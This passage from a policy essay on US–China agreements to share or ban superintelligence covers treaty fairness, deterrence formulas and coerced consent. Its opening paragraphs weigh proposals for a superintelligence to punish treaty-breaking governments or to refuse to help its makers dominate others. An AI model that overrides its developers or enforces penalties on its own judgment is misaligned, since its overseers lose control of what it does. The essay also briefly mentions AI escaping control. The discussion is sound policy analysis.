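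Asking a superintelligence to punish governments raises a further difficulty. The penalty would exceed the gain from breaking the agreement, and it might fall on citizens who had no part in the decision. States would also be letting the superintelligence judge who had acted treacherously, perhaps on disputed evidence, even though many of them want people to keep control of AI. A milder version, in which the system only declined to help its makers dominate others, would raise fewer objections and might reduce the value of a bid for dominance almost as much.

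Manheim doesn't claim his proposal would be enough. He expects it to shift incentives "at least marginally", and says states would still have to negotiate the rules it is meant to reinforce. The proposal takes little effort to adopt, and to have an effect it only has to make a potential violator worry that its AI might take the agreement seriously.

### Whether the agreement would be fair

An agreement that rests on threatened sabotage favours states that can carry out the threat. Besides preserving the present balance between the United States and China, such an agreement could shut other countries out. India or Brazil might be much more powerful in thirty years, but neither could now punish a bid for dominance, so neither would have much influence over the terms.

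In MIRI's draft treaty, for example, the United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council and would decide who else could join it. The other countries in the treaty could take part in the council's debates only if invited, and would accept limits that the United States and China could revise. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where AI is developed, and that having fewer decision-makers would make the treaty quicker to adapt.

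The precedent Scher and colleagues use most is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which was also unequal. It recognised a few nuclear powers and asked all other states to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Its 191 parties show that states will sometimes accept an unequal bargain that makes them safer. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues stress that with superintelligence even one such exception could be catastrophic, so excluding states is dangerous as well as unjust because of the resentment it causes.

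The objection is more serious for an agreement to divide superintelligence than for one to ban it. A ban also protects countries that had no say in it, since they too would suffer if an AI escaped control or its owner dominated the world. An agreement to divide superintelligence between the United States and China would protect the two from each other but leave all other countries exposed to both.

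Under the formula, including other states makes the agreement harder to sustain. If the two leading powers gave a fifth of the benefits to the rest of the world and divided what remained equally, each would have 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the chance of stopping a bid would have to rise from 62.5 to 75 per cent. The actual increase may be smaller, because giving away a fifth of the income might hardly matter to either government if superintelligence made both countries enormously rich. It would be easier to promise excluded states money and medicines than a say in what the superintelligence does, because each new holder of a vote or veto makes the existing holders less powerful.

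A threat also casts doubt on whether a state has really agreed if it was used to obtain the agreement, rather than only to enforce it. People's consent to a contract still counts when they know that a court may enforce it, but it is doubtful when they sign because the other party has threatened them. Similarly, under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter.

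MAIM makes the two kinds of threat hard to separate, because the threat of sabotage exists before negotiations begin. A risky race was worth 0.56 to the confident leader in the background section, so without the threat it would refuse an even split worth 0.5. If it signs only because its rival could disable its project, the threat has obtained its consent.

But the threat probably does not wrong the leader. It takes away a chance to dominate others, and the leader seems to have had no right to that. The rival would not have been choosing freely if the alternative to signing was to wait for the leader to dominate it. The complaint is stronger if the threat also forces the leader to give up harmless uses of AI, or if the rival demands concessions unrelated to AI. An agreement is easier to defend when the threat covers only bids for dominance and applies to every party.

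Doubtful consent would also weaken the agreement in practice. Wildeford and Delaney point out that fear of war could push the United States into a settlement it should have refused. If a later government regarded the settlement as blackmail and valued its share at 0.4 rather than 0.5, a 62.5 per cent chance of being stopped would no longer deter it from making a bid. The parties could reduce this risk by having their legislatures approve the terms and reviewing the shares at fixed intervals. Reviews would also give rising powers a way to gain influence without first acquiring the means of sabotage. But reviews held after one state had superintelligence would be worth little unless the others already shared control of it.
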